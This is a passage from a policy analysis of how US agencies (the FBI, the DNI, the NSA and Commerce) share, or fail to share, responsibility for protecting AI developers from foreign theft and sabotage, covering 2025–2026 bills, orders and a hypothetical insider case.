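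Neither June document contains the word "counterintelligence". But NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within 90 days, and that annex may assign tasks to the FBI or the NCSC.

The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. By early December, no agency appeared to have said publicly whether any companies had joined a partnership under section 4(c), or which ones. This is only weak evidence of failure, because section 4(c) requires no report, public or private. A company with a new arrangement for vetting its staff would also have reasons not to advertise it to foreign intelligence services or to the staff. But the lack of disclosure leaves Congress and smaller developers with little information about the partnerships.

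### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with Trump. Companies that train frontier models agreed to four layers of checks, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: internal controls, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. Trump ordered the change of name the same day.)

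The accord's controls address risks from the models themselves, such as a model helping with chemical weapons or breaking into other people's computers. None of the long extracts in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* deals with foreign theft. An outside auditor could in principle check who can download the weights, and the companies could share reports of suspicious approaches at the regular meetings they have promised to hold to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". However, it has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

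Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the DNI. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as the Associated Press wrote in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The White House has released few details, so most of what is public about its charter comes from press reports, which Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* summarises. Clayton has three vice chairs:

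- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer protection and competition;
- Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel.

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside.

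The task force under the country's top intelligence official has a reported agenda much wider than counterintelligence, covering banking, energy, transport, farming, the water supply, biological threats, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation. The one item that bears directly on theft is whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. The Force has 120 days to report, so its report would be due about February 1, 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Until then it can coordinate and recommend. Clayton's chairmanship gives him no new authority over FBI investigations, and Democrats in Congress have complained that the Force has no basis in legislation.

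According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, created a task force in November to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The task force is also the department's main link to Clayton's group, the Force. AI misuse is mostly a different problem from AI theft, though the same prosecutors may well handle both.

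### What the quantum order does differently

Trump could have given the FBI a clearer role, as he did for quantum computing in the same month. Quantum computing uses the physics of very small particles to tackle problems that ordinary computers cannot handle. On June 22 he signed two orders about it. One deals with protecting data from future quantum computers that could break today's encryption (Willrich, 2026). The other, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), covers the research itself and includes a section on protecting it.

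That section builds on the existing Quantum Information Science and Technology Counterintelligence Protection Team. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the team as led by the FBI, with the Defense Department and the NSA taking part. Its job is to improve protection against foreign threats, coordinate public messages about them and share information with companies and universities. The FBI's director had 60 days to work with seven other officials, including the DNI, the NSA's director and the secretaries of commerce and homeland security, and propose how many more people the team needs.

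Other agencies must coordinate and deconflict with the FBI's team on "all outreach" about quantum security guidance and threats, with no "when practicable" qualifier. A quantum start-up that hears from both the NSA and the Energy Department can reasonably expect that the team knew about both calls, but an AI developer has no such assurance.

The difference between the arrangements for quantum and AI companies is smaller than it looks on paper. The order asked for a staffing proposal, but any new posts depend on money from Congress. The duty to coordinate covers outreach but not investigations, and the team cannot compel a quantum company to do anything. Quantum computing is also a smaller field, where one team might get to know most of the important people, and the team already existed. AI developers are larger and deal with many parts of the government as suppliers, export licence applicants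 and regulated companies. Their size is a reason to give a central team more people, but it doesn't explain why companies with more to steal should have a weaker guarantee that the agencies calling them have talked to each other.

### Following one case through the agencies

Suppose a developer in San Francisco notices that one of its engineers has copied 600 files of training code to a personal account over three weeks. The engineer is a Chinese citizen and a US permanent resident. A colleague then finds him listed as a scientific adviser on the website of a start-up in Shenzhen, a job he never told his employer about.

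The company can cut off the engineer's access, take back his laptop and question him that afternoon. No general federal law requires it to report the theft of its own trade secrets, and its executives may prefer to dismiss him quietly. If the company holds a security clearance, it must report possible espionage at any of its sites to the FBI, but someone there must first decide that an undeclared job at a start-up might be espionage and not just a breach of contract. The reporting law that the Super Intelligence Force is considering might not cover this case either if Congress focused it on hacking, because the engineer used his own password.

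If the company does want help, it could call the FBI's San Francisco office, its contact at the NSA's AI Security Center if it has a partnership, DCSA if it has classified contracts, or BIS if the files might contain technology under export control. Any of them would take the call, but what happens next depends on which one the company chose. A 1994 law requires every federal agency to tell the FBI immediately when classified information may have gone to a foreign power, but commercial training code isn't classified. Executive Order 12333 requires intelligence agencies to report certain crimes to the Justice Department, so the news would probably reach the FBI eventually. But a delay of a day or two can matter. Ding booked his flight to Beijing within a week of Google's questions.

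Once the FBI has the case, its agents must decide whether to treat it as theft or as counterintelligence. For theft, they can ask a judge for a search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime. The download records might be enough. To use the secret wiretaps of counterintelligence work, the FBI has to show a special court probable cause that the engineer is the agent of a foreign power, under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Foreign powers include foreign governments and the companies they direct and control, but not an ordinary start-up, even one that sells to government agencies and wants a state subsidy. The espionage charges against Ding failed on a related point. Prosecutors had to meet a higher standard of proof at trial, but an investigator with only a company website to go on would struggle to show even probable cause.

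Another agency may have the missing fact. The NSA or the CIA might have learned abroad that a Chinese intelligence officer set up the start-up. They can tell the FBI, but they may resist the information's use in court, where it could expose a source. They also don't have to warn the developer, because US intelligence agencies' formal duty to warn covers threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap people, but not threats to their trade secrets.

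Meanwhile, the company wants the engineer out of the building, but an FBI counterintelligence officer might want him at his desk for another month, to see whom he meets and whether he has friends at other laboratories. The FBI can ask the company to wait, but it can't compel the company to keep employing him or promise to cover the loss if he takes another 600 files. Neither June document provides a way to settle this disagreement. If each side had a trusted contact, they might agree on a compromise, such as leaving him in his job with access only to harmless files. This is a reason to build the relationship before a case arises, which the partnerships under section 4(c) could do if they included the FBI.

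The agencies with powers over the start-up can also disrupt the FBI's investigation. The State Department could sanction the start-up, as it did Ding's company. Commerce could restrict exports to it, and might also penalise the engineer if he sent controlled technology to Shenzhen. His access to the files at work was not a violation, because he has a green card and export rules treat permanent residents much like citizens. These steps are all public, so if either department acts while the FBI is still watching the engineer, he will learn from the news that the government is interested in the start-up.

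The case is even harder if the engineer has altered the training data for the developer's next model instead of copying anything. That is foreign influence or sabotage, depending on the alteration, and the Economic Espionage Act doesn't fit it well because he has taken no secret. Prosecutors might use the main federal law against hacking, which also covers damage to computers and data, but they would have to show that he altered the data on purpose. The FBI would need technical help to find the altered data and work out its effect. The NSA's AI Security Center and Commerce's model testers might both be able to help, but no public directive settles which the FBI should ask.

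Someone should also warn the other developers, since a start-up that has recruited an adviser at one laboratory may have recruited more. The FBI, the NCSC, CISA and the NSA can all issue a warning, but the public directives don't require any of them to. Developers could receive four warnings with different advice, or none because each agency assumed another had sent one, and they might hear sooner from a rival's security chief.

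After all this, the developer's security may be unchanged. The engineer copied 600 files over three weeks before anyone noticed, and no agency can generally order a commercial developer to find out why or to set up an alarm. DCSA could require changes where the company handles classified work. The outside auditor under the September accord might ask about it, if the company chose one who considers theft part of the audit.

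## Should one agency lead, and should it be the FBI or the DNI?

In September 2025 the House Intelligence Committee approved a plan to put one official in charge of all American counterintelligence. That official would have worked for the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and could have given orders to the FBI. The FBI objected, and Congress left the plan out of the final law. Hardly any of the argument concerned AI, but it matters to AI developers because at present nobody below the White House can settle a disagreement between agencies about whether to arrest an engineer suspected of theft now or watch him for another month.

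### What the SECURE Act would have changed

The plan's full name was the Strategic Enhancement of Counterintelligence and Unifying Reform Efforts Act, or SECURE Act, and it was one part of the House's yearly intelligence bill. The text, in the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), would have turned the NCSC, which can only coordinate, into a National Counterintelligence Center with the power to command. Its director could have:

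- ordered any intelligence agency, including the FBI's intelligence arm, to carry out a counterintelligence operation;
- run operations directly;
- made an agency wait for the director's agreement before acting;
- read everything the agencies hold on counterintelligence, including investigative files;
- placed a liaison officer inside each agency.

The agencies would have had to report each counterintelligence investigation they opened and each arrest they planned. The director would also have set the annual budget for "strategic" counterintelligence after consulting the agencies, and could have reassigned their staff and money for the first 180 days.

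Under the SECURE Act, the FBI would have had to tell the centre when it opened a counterintelligence investigation of the San Francisco engineer who copied 600 files and advised a start-up in Shenzhen. The centre could then have searched the CIA's and NSA's records for the start-up and decided whether the FBI should wait before confronting the engineer. It could also have warned other developers, since the bill required it to set up a way of sharing information about suspected foreign spies with private companies. At present, these steps depend on agencies choosing to contact each other.

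The bill would have left other gaps. The company could still have dismissed the engineer without telling anyone. The director was to "lead and direct all efforts of the Federal Government", but he could require departments outside the intelligence community only to provide information for assessing the damage spies had done. He could order or delay operations only by intelligence agencies. Commerce's export-control agency is not one of them, so it could still have restricted exports to the start-up while the FBI was watching the engineer. The bill would also have added the centre to the 1994 law on reporting leaks to the FBI, but that law doesn't cover commercial training code.

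### The supporters' case

The American government has set up several bodies to coordinate counterintelligence, none of which could give agencies orders. In 1994, after the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had sold secrets to Moscow for almost nine years, President Clinton created one that was also called the National Counterintelligence Center. A new office replaced it in 2001, Congress wrote that office into law in 2002, the DNI took it over a few years later, and the NCSC absorbed it in 2014. Supporters of the SECURE Act could reasonably say that another body without the power to give orders would bring the same result.

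They also argued that the agencies work in isolation and react too late to China and Russia, according to Defence24's *Tulsi Gabbard, Kash Patel and the Struggle to Redesign US Counterintelligence*, which cites The Washington Times. Colin Pascal, a former director of operations for the Army's foreign counterintelligence unit, made the best version of this argument, republished in the House Intelligence Committee's *What They Are Saying* (2025). He called every high-profile arrest "a success following failure", because by then a foreign service has already recruited someone without being noticed for a while. He added that an arrest can waste an opportunity if the government had other ways to deal with the spy.

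His point applies especially to AI, because an arrest can't take back a training method that a rival has already learned. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files in May 2022, and prosecutors charged him in March 2024. In that time, a rival could have used a good method in two or three generations of models. An agency that judges itself by arrests may put too little work into finding out which laboratory a foreign service will approach next.

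It is less obvious that moving authority to the DNI would change these habits. The committee's collection of supportive comments includes one from Charles Faddis, a former CIA officer, who thought the reform would make counterintelligence more vigorous but asked, "Who is going to do it?" In his view, the FBI doesn't know how to run such operations and the CIA has forgotten. If he is right, the new director would have had the authority to order these operations but not the people who could run them.

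### The FBI's letter

In October 2025 the FBI told Congress in a letter that it "strongly" opposed making the DNI's office the lead agency, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *FBI Opposes Gabbard Role in Counterintelligence* (2025). Firstpost's *Gabbard vs Kash Patel round-2 building up?* (2025) noted that the letter was unsigned. The bureau argued that the change would cause confusion and give the DNI's office some control over prosecutions.

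A clause in the bill was meant to address the second objection by stating that nothing in the section on the centre's powers affected the Attorney General's authority to prosecute federal crimes. But prosecutors depend on evidence that FBI agents collect, and the bill would also have widened the legal definition of counterintelligence to include efforts to "deter, disrupt, investigate, exploit" foreign spying. Under that definition, interviewing a suspect or searching his home could count as counterintelligence. If the centre's director had told the FBI to seek agreement before such activities, agents could not have gone ahead without it, which could have held up a case that the Attorney General still had the authority to bring.

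This could cause confusion, because one investigation often has a criminal side and an intelligence side. The FBI searched Ding's home the day before his one-way flight to Beijing. The bill had no rule for settling the disagreement if a prosecutor had wanted that search and the centre had preferred to let him fly and see whom he met. A centre that could be reached at night and rarely intervened would have caused little trouble, but the bill did not require either.

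Some opponents of the SECURE Act overstated its scope. In *Risking a National Security Disaster*, Kessler (2025) wrote that the bill would move primary responsibility for both counterterrorism and counterintelligence from the FBI to an office without law enforcement powers, but it dealt only with counterintelligence. He was right that the office lacked those powers, which matter a good deal when suspects live in California and the government needs warrants to find out what they are doing.

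Personal and political distrust made the question harder to settle. Stein (2025), in *New in SpyWeek*, quotes the journalists Quinta Jurecic and Shane Harris, who wrote that the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, seemed to regard the FBI's Counterintelligence Division as irredeemably hostile to Trump. According to Defence24, FBI sources had also accused Joe Kent, a senior official under Gabbard, of exceeding his authority in the investigation into the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The FBI and Gabbard's office later declared "full cooperation", but after these disputes the bureau was unlikely to welcome a bill that would have opened every counterintelligence file to her staff.

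Defence24 describes a deep political split in Congress, but the split didn't always follow party lines. The House committee sent the bill to the full House by unanimous consent, although its Republicans had voted down a series of Democratic amendments by 14 to 12. The bill had many other provisions, so this consent doesn't show that every member liked the SECURE Act.

### What Congress has done instead

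The intelligence bill became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, Public Law 119-60, without the SECURE Act, and the NCSC kept its name and its limited role. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, said "we still have work to do" in the House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford, Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025). He did get a provision that makes the FBI more open with Congress about its counterintelligence investigations of candidates and federal office-holders, but it doesn't help AI companies.

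Crawford's committee proposed milder changes the next year. In its bill for fiscal 2027, which it passed on July 20, 2026, the committee promises "iterative progress" on counterintelligence (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). The bill would give the NCSC a larger part in sharing information about threats, especially with state and local governments, and put more emphasis on training. It would also require the FBI to show Congress how much it spends on counterterrorism and how much on counterintelligence. The committee can't easily see what the FBI spends on countering foreign spies, which makes it hard to debate whether the bureau neglects them.

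The Senate's bill, which the Intelligence Committee passed in May by 14 votes to 3 (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026), would instead limit the DNI's role. Section 308 would deny the DNI "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". The same words appear in the law that governs the CIA's director, and Congress first wrote them in 1947 to prevent the creation of a secret police. The ban would make it very hard to set up a centre like the one in the SECURE Act, which would have run counterintelligence operations inside the United States from the DNI's office. A House committee had voted to give the DNI's office such operations within the previous nine months.

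The Senate bill would also spread counterintelligence officers more widely, with offices at the Treasury (section 505) and Commerce (section 606). The Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) had already proposed counterintelligence support for the Treasury's networks and systems in its previous bill. Such offices have to protect their own departments first, but that would still help AI developers, because companies give the Treasury confidential details when it reviews a foreign investment and give Commerce technical information in export licence applications and model tests. A spy who couldn't get into a well-guarded laboratory might find some of what he wanted in government files. Chinese hackers broke into the Treasury's computers in late 2024.

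Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, voted against the bill. In his statement, *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (Gorge News Center, 2026), he objected that the bill would end Senate confirmation of the NCSC's director while putting that director in charge of the new office at Commerce. He called the office a "wrongheaded and unnecessary expansion" of the intelligence community. He also objected that the bill would end confirmation for the head of the National Counterterrorism Center and for the top lawyers at the CIA and the DNI's office, and that it left out protections for whistleblowers.

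His objection about confirmation seems right. Senators get few chances to question the head of an agency that works mostly in secret, and it is odd to remove one just as the job grows. The case against the Commerce office is weaker, since the Energy Department has had its own counterintelligence officers for decades and Commerce now holds information that foreign services want. Still, developers work with Commerce's model testers by choice, and they may tell the testers less if they come to think that whatever they say will reach an intelligence officer in the same department.

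Section 810 may be the part of the Senate bill that matters most for AI theft. It concerns the definition of a "foreign instrumentality", a body that a foreign government controls, in the law on economic espionage. The espionage case against Ding failed in August, three months after the committee finished its bill, over that law's required link to a foreign government. Changing the definition could help prosecutors when a thief clearly meant to benefit a Chinese company and the dispute was over whether the state controlled it, but not when they couldn't prove what the thief intended.

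Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explained that the intelligence bill usually passes as part of the defence act, and that in mid-November negotiators still had to agree on this year's version. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected it to be settled together with defence spending, which is also in dispute. If the bills have not passed by January, they lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Crawford's party will no longer choose what goes into the next bills.

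### Feith's alternative

In his testimony to Crawford's committee, David Feith proposed that the intelligence community lead a formal effort, together with the FBI and the departments of commerce, defence, energy and homeland security, to identify companies as they cross his "counterintelligence threshold". The agencies would assess what has become strategically important at each company and how China is trying to get it. Feith avoided the dispute over which agency should command the others.

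A company that crossed the threshold could choose to receive better intelligence about threats, a named counterintelligence contact, a security assessment, cyber assistance, and advice on insiders and foreign investors. It would face stronger duties later, and only if it took on classified information or sensitive government contracts. Feith didn't want to turn every promising start-up into a defence contractor, but he said a founder who receives a suspicious approach should know whom to call and get useful help. For frontier developers he wanted a firmer bargain, in which the government supplies classified warnings and help with vetting, and the companies meet serious standards for access, monitoring and their suppliers' security.

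The plan suits small firms best. OpenAI and Anthropic are well-known targets, but a company of 15 people with a much cheaper way to train models might cross the threshold before anyone in government has heard of it. Finding such firms requires people who read research papers and talk to investors, but it doesn't require any power over the FBI's cases. The DNI could start this work now under existing law.

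Feith left out details that would decide whether his proposal worked, including how to measure the threshold. A rule based on funding or computing power would be easy to apply but would miss the 15-person company, while one based on expert judgment could end up favouring firms with political connections. A foreign intelligence service could also use the list to choose targets, so someone would have to guard it closely, even though agents in a dozen field offices would need parts of it. Founders would also need a named contact within the intelligence community. Feith named the FBI as one partner among several, but it could fill that role because it has offices near most of the companies.

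### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

The government already has some experience with such a joint body. In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop hostile states from acquiring technologies such as AI, supercomputers and quantum computers. It brought together FBI agents, Commerce's export-control agents, Homeland Security investigators and federal prosecutors in a dozen metropolitan areas. No agency was put in charge of the others. Each kept its own powers, and the team worked out which powers suited each case.

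The Strike Force produced cases quickly. That May the Justice Department announced the first five, and two of them involved software engineers accused of taking source code from American companies to benefit Chinese competitors. One was Weibao Wang, who had worked on self-driving technology at Apple. Agents searched his home in 2018, and he flew to China the same night. The Justice Department later credited the Strike Force with coordinating the charges against Ding.

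This is a decent record for a law enforcement team, but it also shows the limits of one. Wang was in China, out of reach, long before anyone charged him. In Ding's case, Google noticed the uploads. Prosecutors and export agents are good at choosing charges once they have a suspect, and they would probably have handled the San Francisco engineer well if his employer had reported him. They are less likely to warn a developer that a foreign intelligence service is interested in it, because that information usually comes from an intelligence agency.

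Accounts conflict on whether the Strike Force still exists. The Justice Department credited it in February 2025, when prosecutors added charges against Ding, but there have since been reports of its closure. No statute created the Strike Force, so the two departments could close it, or stop assigning people to it, without a vote or an announcement. A developer that had built up contacts through it might find out only when it tried to reach them. A centre established by law, as under the SECURE Act, would be harder to close or abandon in this way.

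### Who has the people?

Plans to give the DNI's office more responsibility have coincided with efforts to shrink it. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that she would cut it by more than 40 per cent, saying it had grown bloated. She left in June 2026, and Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in national security, took over temporarily. He had promised Trump that he would fire more of the office's staff, according to a senior official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His targets were people he thought couldn't succeed at other agencies and others he regarded as sympathetic to Democrats.

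In his first week, Pulte dismissed Gabbard's political appointees and sent dozens of people on loan from other agencies back to them, according to The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?* Its author, who helped write the 2004 law that created the DNI, was appalled by Pulte but agreed that the office was bloated. Sending people back may do little harm to their home agencies, but it does more harm to a coordinating centre, which depends on officers who know the FBI or the NSA from the inside and can call a former colleague.

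Jay Clayton, the current DNI, is at least the third person to run the office in 2026. The office may also get less money. The House's bill for fiscal 2026 would have authorised $674.5 million, excluding classified sums, for the account that pays for the DNI's management of the agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise $568 million and abolish several of the office's units. The two figures come from different chambers, so the difference between them isn't an actual cut, but they suggest that the Senate isn't preparing the office to direct the FBI.

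The FBI has also lost experienced people or reassigned them. Rep. Krishnamoorthi's office cites press reports from December 2025 that the bureau was regularly assigning specialists on China, Russia and Iran to immigration enforcement. Former agents said this gave foreign operatives "greater room to maneuver". Meng (2026), a Democratic congresswoman from New York, wrote to the FBI's director in March about the firing of staff from a counterintelligence unit called CI-12. According to the New York Sun article she cited, the unit investigated Iranian threats, and the bureau dismissed the staff for their part in the search for classified documents at Trump's Mar-a-Lago home.

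Both letters come from opponents of the administration and rely on anonymous or former officials, so the scale of the losses is uncertain. The FBI replied that it had achieved "record results in 2025". That may be true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because arrests in 2025 came largely from investigations that began earlier and, if Pascal is right, a high number of arrests partly reflects recruitments that nobody prevented. The number of agents who work full-time on Chinese economic spying, and how many of them can read a training log, would be a better answer, but the FBI hasn't published those figures.

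Neither the FBI nor the DNI's office looks ready to take on the whole job. The FBI's problem is easier to fix because it can quickly bring back specialists on loan to immigration work, while the DNI's office would have to hire and train people for operations it has never run.

### How much command is worth having

Putting one agency in charge would help most with sharing information. If the CIA knows who is behind a start-up and the FBI knows who advises it, someone should be able to make them share what they know that day. This power would be fairly safe as long as the rules on Americans' private data still applied. Congress could require the FBI to tell the NCSC when it opens a case involving an AI developer, and require other agencies to answer the FBI's questions by a deadline, without giving anyone a veto over an arrest.

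Giving the DNI command over operations at home would be a much worse choice. The DNI's office has no field offices and no agents who can carry out a search, and the Attorney General has to approve applications for the secret wiretaps used in counterintelligence, so the Justice Department would remain involved in every serious case, whatever the SECURE Act required. The FBI's agents also know how to gather evidence that a court will accept. The DNI's office doesn't have to defend its work in court, and its orders could easily spoil a case, for example if they led someone to question a suspect in a way that a judge later found improper.

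A DNI might also use the power in domestic politics. In early 2026 Gabbard took NCSC staff to Fulton County, Georgia, where the FBI was searching for election records. According to Fox News, she told Congress that they were there because the NCSC leads counterintelligence on election security, and that they were not present while agents carried out the warrant. Even on her account, a broad counterintelligence mandate brought intelligence officials close to a domestic political dispute. With the SECURE Act's powers, she could have ordered the FBI to act or gone ahead without it. Section 308 of the Senate bill therefore looks like a sensible precaution.

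None of this makes the FBI reliable. It abused its powers in the 1960s, and the firings at CI-12 suggest that political loyalty affects who works there now. It also failed for years to catch Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents, who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until 2001. For part of that time, the FBI was investigating an innocent CIA officer instead. People usually cite the Ames case to argue for bringing in the FBI early. The Hanssen case is just as good a reason to let someone outside the FBI see its files.

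For AI developers, the most workable division would have the FBI lead on suspects inside the United States and on day-to-day contact with companies, while the DNI's office works out which companies foreign services are targeting and makes sure the FBI is told. If the two disagreed about whether to arrest a suspect or keep watching, the Attorney General and the DNI could decide together within a day or two, with the Attorney General having the final say if a warrant or a charge was involved. Trump could order most of this without Congress. His quantum order already gives an FBI-led team a central role in contacts with companies, and an AI version could copy much of it. But the arrangement would need agents who stay in the job for years and get to know the laboratories' security chiefs, which they can't do if they spend every other month on immigration cases.

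## What part should the NSA and the Defense Department play?

The FBI can investigate an engineer who copies 600 files of training code, but it is less able to help developers prevent such thefts. For prevention, Congress has mostly turned to the NSA, which knows how foreign hackers work. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, also has decades of experience making private companies guard secrets through security rules in their contracts. But the department also buys AI, and in 2026 it has been fighting one of the leading developers in court.

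### What the AI Security Center does

The NSA created its AI Security Center in 2023, inside its office for working with companies on cybersecurity. The agency's web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which uses the administration's new term for AI, gives the Center's mission as promoting secure AI in national security systems (the government's most sensitive networks) and the "Defense Industrial Base" (the companies that supply the military). A developer with no government customers is therefore not central to that mission, although the page also invites partnerships with industry in general.

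The Center looks for weaknesses in AI systems, works with outside experts and publishes advice. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* mentions guidance on protecting training data, which the Center released with the FBI, CISA and foreign governments. The NSA describes AI security as keeping systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Poisoned data can make a model learn the wrong thing, and copying the weights reveals the whole model to a thief.

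The argument for having the NSA help protect AI developers is that it both intercepts foreign communications and defends against hacking, and each job helps the other. If its interceptors learn that a foreign hacking unit has found a flaw in the software that manages clusters of AI chips, its defenders can work out how the unit would use the flaw, test a fix and tell developers what to look for in their logs. A private security firm would usually have to wait for the first attack before it could do this.

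This works best against hackers who take orders over a network that the NSA can monitor. It would probably have done little to stop Linwei Ding, who pasted Google's files into a note-taking app. Prosecutors accused him of intending to benefit the Chinese government, but they didn't have to show that the government had asked him for anything, and there may have been no orders to intercept.

The NSA also benefits when some flaws stay unpatched, because it can use them against foreign targets. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Section 710 of the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would have the NSA's director judge whether this process identifies flaws in AI well enough. Developers might reasonably prefer someone outside the NSA to make that judgment.

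### The Readiness Act and what became law

In June 2025 two Republicans and two Democrats in the House introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would have required the Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting advanced AI from foreign states and other well-funded thieves. The playbook would have covered only AI whose theft the NSA's director considered a grave threat to national security, such as models that match human experts in hacking, biological weapons or AI research.

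The Center would have started with vulnerabilities at data centres and developers, especially ones that ordinary computer security, such as protecting accounts, misses. For example, *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that says attackers can reconstruct the design of a small model from the electricity its hardware uses.

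The Center would then have identified what would help a thief most, including models and "core insights" about how to train them. This may have been the most useful part of the bill. No developer can guard everything equally well, and the NSA can find out what foreign developers lack, so it is in a better position than any company to rank the targets. The bill let the agency put detailed assessments in a classified annex, because a spy could use the ranking too.

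The bill also required the playbook to include strategies for detecting, preventing and responding to cyber threats. Its last two elements went much further. The Center would have had to say at what level of security, if any, the government would need to be substantially involved in developing or overseeing the most advanced AI. It would also have had to describe a hypothetical project to build such AI in a highly secure government facility, with vetted staff, protected weights and emergency plans. The bill said that the question about security levels gave the government no new power to regulate. Even so, developers may see a study of how the government could build advanced AI as preparation for taking over their work.

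Senators Todd Young (Republican) and Mark Kelly (Democrat) left that study out of their version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). They added protection against sabotage, measures on vetting and counterintelligence, and material for classified briefings. Congress then put a shorter text into section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025), from which it had dropped the SECURE Act.

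| Element | House bill | Senate bill | Law of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What would help a thief most | Yes | Yes, and what would help a saboteur | Yes, and what would help a saboteur |
| Detection and response | Yes | Yes, with staff vetting and counterintelligence | Cyber threats only |
| Study of government-built AI | Yes | No | No |
| Consulting developers | Required | Required | Optional |
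| Final report to Congress | Within 270 days | Within 365 days | None |

Part of the Readiness Act is law. The NSA's director must develop and publish guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states, but section 6601 sets no deadline and allows the director to share the guidance at a classified level. The guidance could exist without most developers having seen it, and no developer has to follow it.

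The missing words about vetting matter more than the missing study, because guidance that covers only cyber threats would leave out human spying, which the RAND specialists rated highly feasible. The NSA could still cover insiders, since the law doesn't forbid it. But the FBI knows more about how foreign services recruit people, and the law permits the NSA to consult the FBI but doesn't require it to.

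### The Senate's pilot and test-bed

Section 701 of the Senate bill would give the Center a more active role. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Center would start a three-year pilot programme to share intelligence with AI companies about attempts to steal from them, sabotage their systems or copy their models' abilities without permission. It could brief companies individually or in groups. It would have to prepare versions of secret reports that companies can use, for example by separating a warning from the details that would reveal its source.

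In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026), the Senate Intelligence Committee describes this as a pilot for "frontier" developers, but the bill covers any company that develops, deploys or operates AI models or the infrastructure behind them, however modest the models, if it provides those services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. Feith's company of 15 people with a much cheaper way to train models would get no warnings unless it first won one of them as a customer. A participating company couldn't pass a warning on to that start-up without the NSA's agreement, because it may otherwise share the intelligence only with other eligible companies and intelligence agencies.

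The pilot has some good safeguards. The NSA couldn't choose participants in a way that gave one supplier an advantage over another, or exclude a company for the political views of its owners or staff. The Center could share threat information but couldn't use the pilot to set standards for developing AI. Information that companies gave the government would be exempt from public disclosure and would keep its trade secret protection.

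That last point may matter more than it appears to. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (April 2026) noted that the main law on sharing cyber threat information, passed in 2015, had expired in January. The law had given legal protection to companies that told the government about attacks. Without something similar, a developer's lawyers have good reason to advise against reporting them.

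Section 704 would have the Center open a secure, subsidised test-bed where academic and private researchers could study AI security. They could test unreleased commercial models if the developers agreed, and the NSA could restrict the researchers' publications only to protect classified or proprietary information. Developers would receive voluntary advice based on the results. Outside researchers rarely get this kind of access, and they may find flaws that a developer's own staff have stopped noticing. But holding several companies' unreleased models in one place would also make the test-bed an attractive target for theft.

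The section also has a drafting problem, because it requires the NSA to rely as far as possible on computing resources provided under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Some programmes from that period have continued, but the test-bed would probably need its own funding.

The Senate Intelligence Committee has also heard repeatedly that nobody is talking enough to leading AI companies about counterintelligence. Its report therefore directs the NCSC and the FBI's Counterintelligence Division to write a joint strategy for briefing AI companies and researchers and collecting information they volunteer. The strategy would cover almost the same subjects as the NSA's pilot, but companies wouldn't need a government contract to take part, so it is the better route for small developers. The committee has therefore proposed two channels for nearly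 the same warnings, without saying which should carry a warning that fits both.

The House Intelligence Committee says its bill would "codify and expand" the Center's role. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill would also strengthen the sharing of information about AI threats across the government. The defence act that would normally carry these bills has been in difficulty since the summer. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed its version in July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version.

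### Security through contracts

The defence industry works under much stricter rules than any in these bills. A company that wants classified work needs a facility clearance, which is a decision by the government that the company can be trusted with secrets. A government agency or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it for a contract that requires access to classified information. The company then signs a security agreement, appoints officials responsible for security and insider threats, and has its senior managers vetted.

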